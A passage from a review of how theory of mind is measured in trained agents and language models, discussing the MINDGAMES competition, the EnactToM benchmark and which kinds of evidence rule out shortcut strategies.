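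Aru and colleagues argue that no task requires only theory of mind, and that training reinforces any strategy that earns reward. Psychologists can learn about children from the Sally-Anne test because children do not learn theory of mind by taking it repeatedly. An agent trained on the test may pass it in a way that is not evidence of its abilities elsewhere. The researchers therefore recommend training agents in open-ended worlds with many kinds of task, and then examining the agents' networks.

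Riemer and colleagues reply that a capability should be defined by the problem it solves, and that it makes no practical difference whether an agent has an explicit model of other minds. Aru and colleagues partly agree, noting that people also use shortcuts, especially when they are busy with something else.

This reply, like the similar defence of Silver and colleagues' hypothesis, holds only for a rule that also works in situations that were not in training. On the food game's open grid, an agent that correctly combines the positions and the dominant's direction has worked out what the dominant sees, whatever we call the method. The rule becomes a shortcut only when someone adds a wall and the agent ignores it. Since nobody can test every situation, how the network reaches its answer still matters for predicting what it will do in untested ones.

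### MINDGAMES

*MINDGAMES* (2026) describes a competition held with the 2025 NeurIPS machine-learning conference, in which 76 teams entered 944 agents. The agents played four text games:

| Game | Players | The task |
|---|---|---|
| Colonel Blotto | 2 | Divide troops between three battlefields without seeing the opponent's division |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3 | Talk, then cooperate or defect with each of the others, over several rounds |
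| Codenames | 4, in two teams | Give or interpret one-word clues to a set of target words |
| Secret Mafia | 6 | Identify the secret mafia members, or avoid being identified as one |

Each agent had a TrueSkill rating, an estimate of its skill and of how uncertain that estimate is. A surprising result changes the rating more than an expected one. One division allowed only open models with fewer than 9 billion parameters, and the other had no limit.

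The team In2AI used RL to train an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model that came first in both divisions of the track combining the first three games. In the unlimited division, it beat agents that prompted GPT-5. Reward can therefore make a small model very competitive at such games, but it is less clear that the training taught general social skills. Another team's fine-tuned agents learned to exploit particular troop divisions in Colonel Blotto and to always defect in the prisoner's dilemma. The organisers warn that many of the trained agents seem to exploit the opponents they met in training. Success in one game also doesn't require a general ability, since a network with only 6.8 million parameters won 78.4% of its Colonel Blotto games.

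The prisoner's dilemma in this contest is also a poor test of cooperation, because the scoring makes constant defection a sensible policy. At the end, the player or players with the highest total get +1 and everyone else gets −1. Three players who always defect tie and get +1 each, as do three who always cooperate, while a lone defector among cooperators wins outright.

The organisers' own audit concentrates on illegal moves. In Secret Mafia, the top agent in the small-model division made an error in 4 of its 130 games, but an opponent made one in 129 of them, and 61 games ended because of an opponent's error. These games lasted fewer than three turns on average, compared with 8 to 12 for a normal game. The ranking therefore mostly measured which agents could avoid errors for longest. Codenames had the same problem to a lesser degree, with illegal clues ending 38.6% of games. As a rule of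 thumb, the organisers suggest not counting a ranking as evidence of strategic skill if more than about 30% of games contain errors and the typical game ends before half its expected length.

The prisoner's dilemma had no recorded errors, partly because its moves are simple and partly because the software replaced every invalid move with "cooperate". Such substitutions can seriously distort results. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026) corrected their own earlier findings because a length limit had cut off some models' answers and their software had silently filled in the missing moves with fixed ones. This invalidated the published profile of one model, Kimi K2.

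### EnactToM

*EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark that measures literal and functional theory of mind on the same tasks. It has 300 tasks in simulated homes, nearly all for two or three agents. Each agent can enter only some of the rooms, has some private information and can send only a few messages. In one task, only one agent knew which cabinet an object had to go on, and it told its partners after they had already put the object on the wrong one.

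An AI coding agent writes the tasks, and automatic checks reject unsuitable ones. The most important check gives every agent all the private information. If the agents still fail, the benchmark excludes the task because it is too hard for reasons unrelated to what they know about each other. Without this check, 51% of the generated tasks were impossible even with full information.

The functional score is the share of runs in which the agents achieve the physical goal. For the literal score, each agent answers questions at the end about what another agent knows. The "hard" tasks differ from the "standard" ones in how the coding agent produced them. As examples to build on, it received tasks of which 90% had defeated existing models, compared with 80% for the standard set. The average scores of the four models with complete results were, in per cent:

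| Model | Standard, functional | Standard, literal | Hard, functional | Hard, literal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-Pro | 39.2 | 27.5 | 6.7 | 63.3 |
| Gemini-Flash | 42.5 | 27.5 | 4.2 | 42.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.5 | 17.5 | 3.3 | 44.2 |
| o3 | 12.5 | 34.2 | 5.0 | 52.5 |

Juneja and colleagues emphasise a stricter measure, which requires a model to complete a task in all three of its runs. All seven models they tested scored 0% on this measure for the hard tasks. This result adds little to the average success rates, because a model with a 6.7% chance of success in each independent run would succeed in all three only about three times in 10,000.

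They conclude that models can report what their partners know but cannot reliably use it. The results on the hard tasks support this, but on the standard tasks both Gemini models completed tasks more often than they answered the questions correctly. The procedure for making hard tasks favoured those on which models had failed to act, so low functional scores were to be expected. All seven models had higher literal scores on the hard tasks, which suggests that the questions there were easier. Judging by the percentages, the comparison used about 40 tasks of each kind, although each set contains 150.

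Juneja and colleagues examined 40 failures and attributed 37 to poor handling of who knew what, such as withholding a fact or asking a partner to act in a room it could not enter. When the researchers relaxed their check on the wording of the private information, the success rate rose from 26.7% to 43.5%, because some of the wording now told agents how to coordinate. Agents may also fail to coordinate for reasons other than misunderstanding a partner. *ToMAS* (2026) cites evidence that capable models can coordinate poorly even when they lose nothing by helping, and treats this as a lack of cooperation.

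### What each kind of evidence can rule out

Roughly from weakest to strongest, the main kinds of evidence are:

| Evidence | What a good result rules out |
|---|---|
| High reward in training | The agent has learned nothing useful |
| Success with held-out co-players | It depends on the habits of its training partners |
| Success on held-out tasks | It depends on one layout, story template or set of rules |
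| The right response when only another agent's knowledge or belief changes | It ignores what the other agent knows or believes |
| Interventions inside the network | It represents the other agent's view but does not use it |

An agent can earn high reward in training by learning a rule that works only on the training tasks. Sarangi and Salam's models scored high on the datasets they were trained on but hardly improved on others.

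Held-out co-players make this less likely, but they can mislead if one way of playing suits all of them. Riemer and colleagues propose a check that a researcher can make before testing any agent. The researcher takes the best response to one co-player, uses it against another, and measures the regret, which is the number of points lost compared with the best response to that second co-player. The regret is then averaged over many such pairs. In rock-paper-scissors against single-move co-players, paper has a regret of 0 against rock, 1 against paper and 2 against scissors, for an average of 1 per round. If the average is close to 0, an agent can do well with unfamiliar co-players without distinguishing between them. The check does not cover scenarios in which the co-players complete the task themselves, as happened in one of Melting Pot's kitchens.

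An agent can fail a held-out task because it lacks some skill other than the social one being tested. Overcooked agents trained in a single kitchen scored zero in new ones because they could no longer cook, so their scores are weak evidence about whether they could adapt to a partner. An agent can also pass a new task without the social skill if a shortcut from the old task still works, which is why the audit of belief datasets searched for simple rules first.

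The most direct behavioural test is to change only what another agent knows or believes, as Hare and colleagues did with their chimpanzees. Ackerman's game is a good modern example. Adding events that changed nobody's beliefs had little consistent effect on models that answered without written reasoning, but adding events that made a belief false and then true again lowered the accuracy of those that had been succeeding. A model that responded only to the length of the story would not show this pattern. In language, however, it is hard to change a belief without also changing the wording, which can itself affect the results. *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025) cites earlier evidence that small alterations to theory-of-mind tasks drastically lowered models' scores. When Pechon-Elkins and Chun reworded a bluffing game without changing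 its rules, GPT-4o-mini's rate of bluffing rose from 8% to at least 65%, while Claude Haiku's stayed near 59%. A fair test therefore also needs to vary the wording while keeping every belief the same.

None of these tests show how the agent reaches its decision. Linear probes can show that a network contains information about another agent's view, but not that it uses the information. Aru and colleagues recommend also removing the part of the network that seems to hold this information and checking whether the agent still succeeds. Either result can be misread, because an agent that still succeeds may have a second copy of the information elsewhere, and one that fails may have needed the missing part for something else, such as finding the food.

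A more precise intervention would be to change that part from "the dominant sees the food" to "the dominant does not see the food", keep the scene the same, and check whether the subordinate now goes to eat. Even this would be ambiguous in Labash and colleagues' game, as the probes are, because the food that the dominant sees is always the food that brings a penalty.
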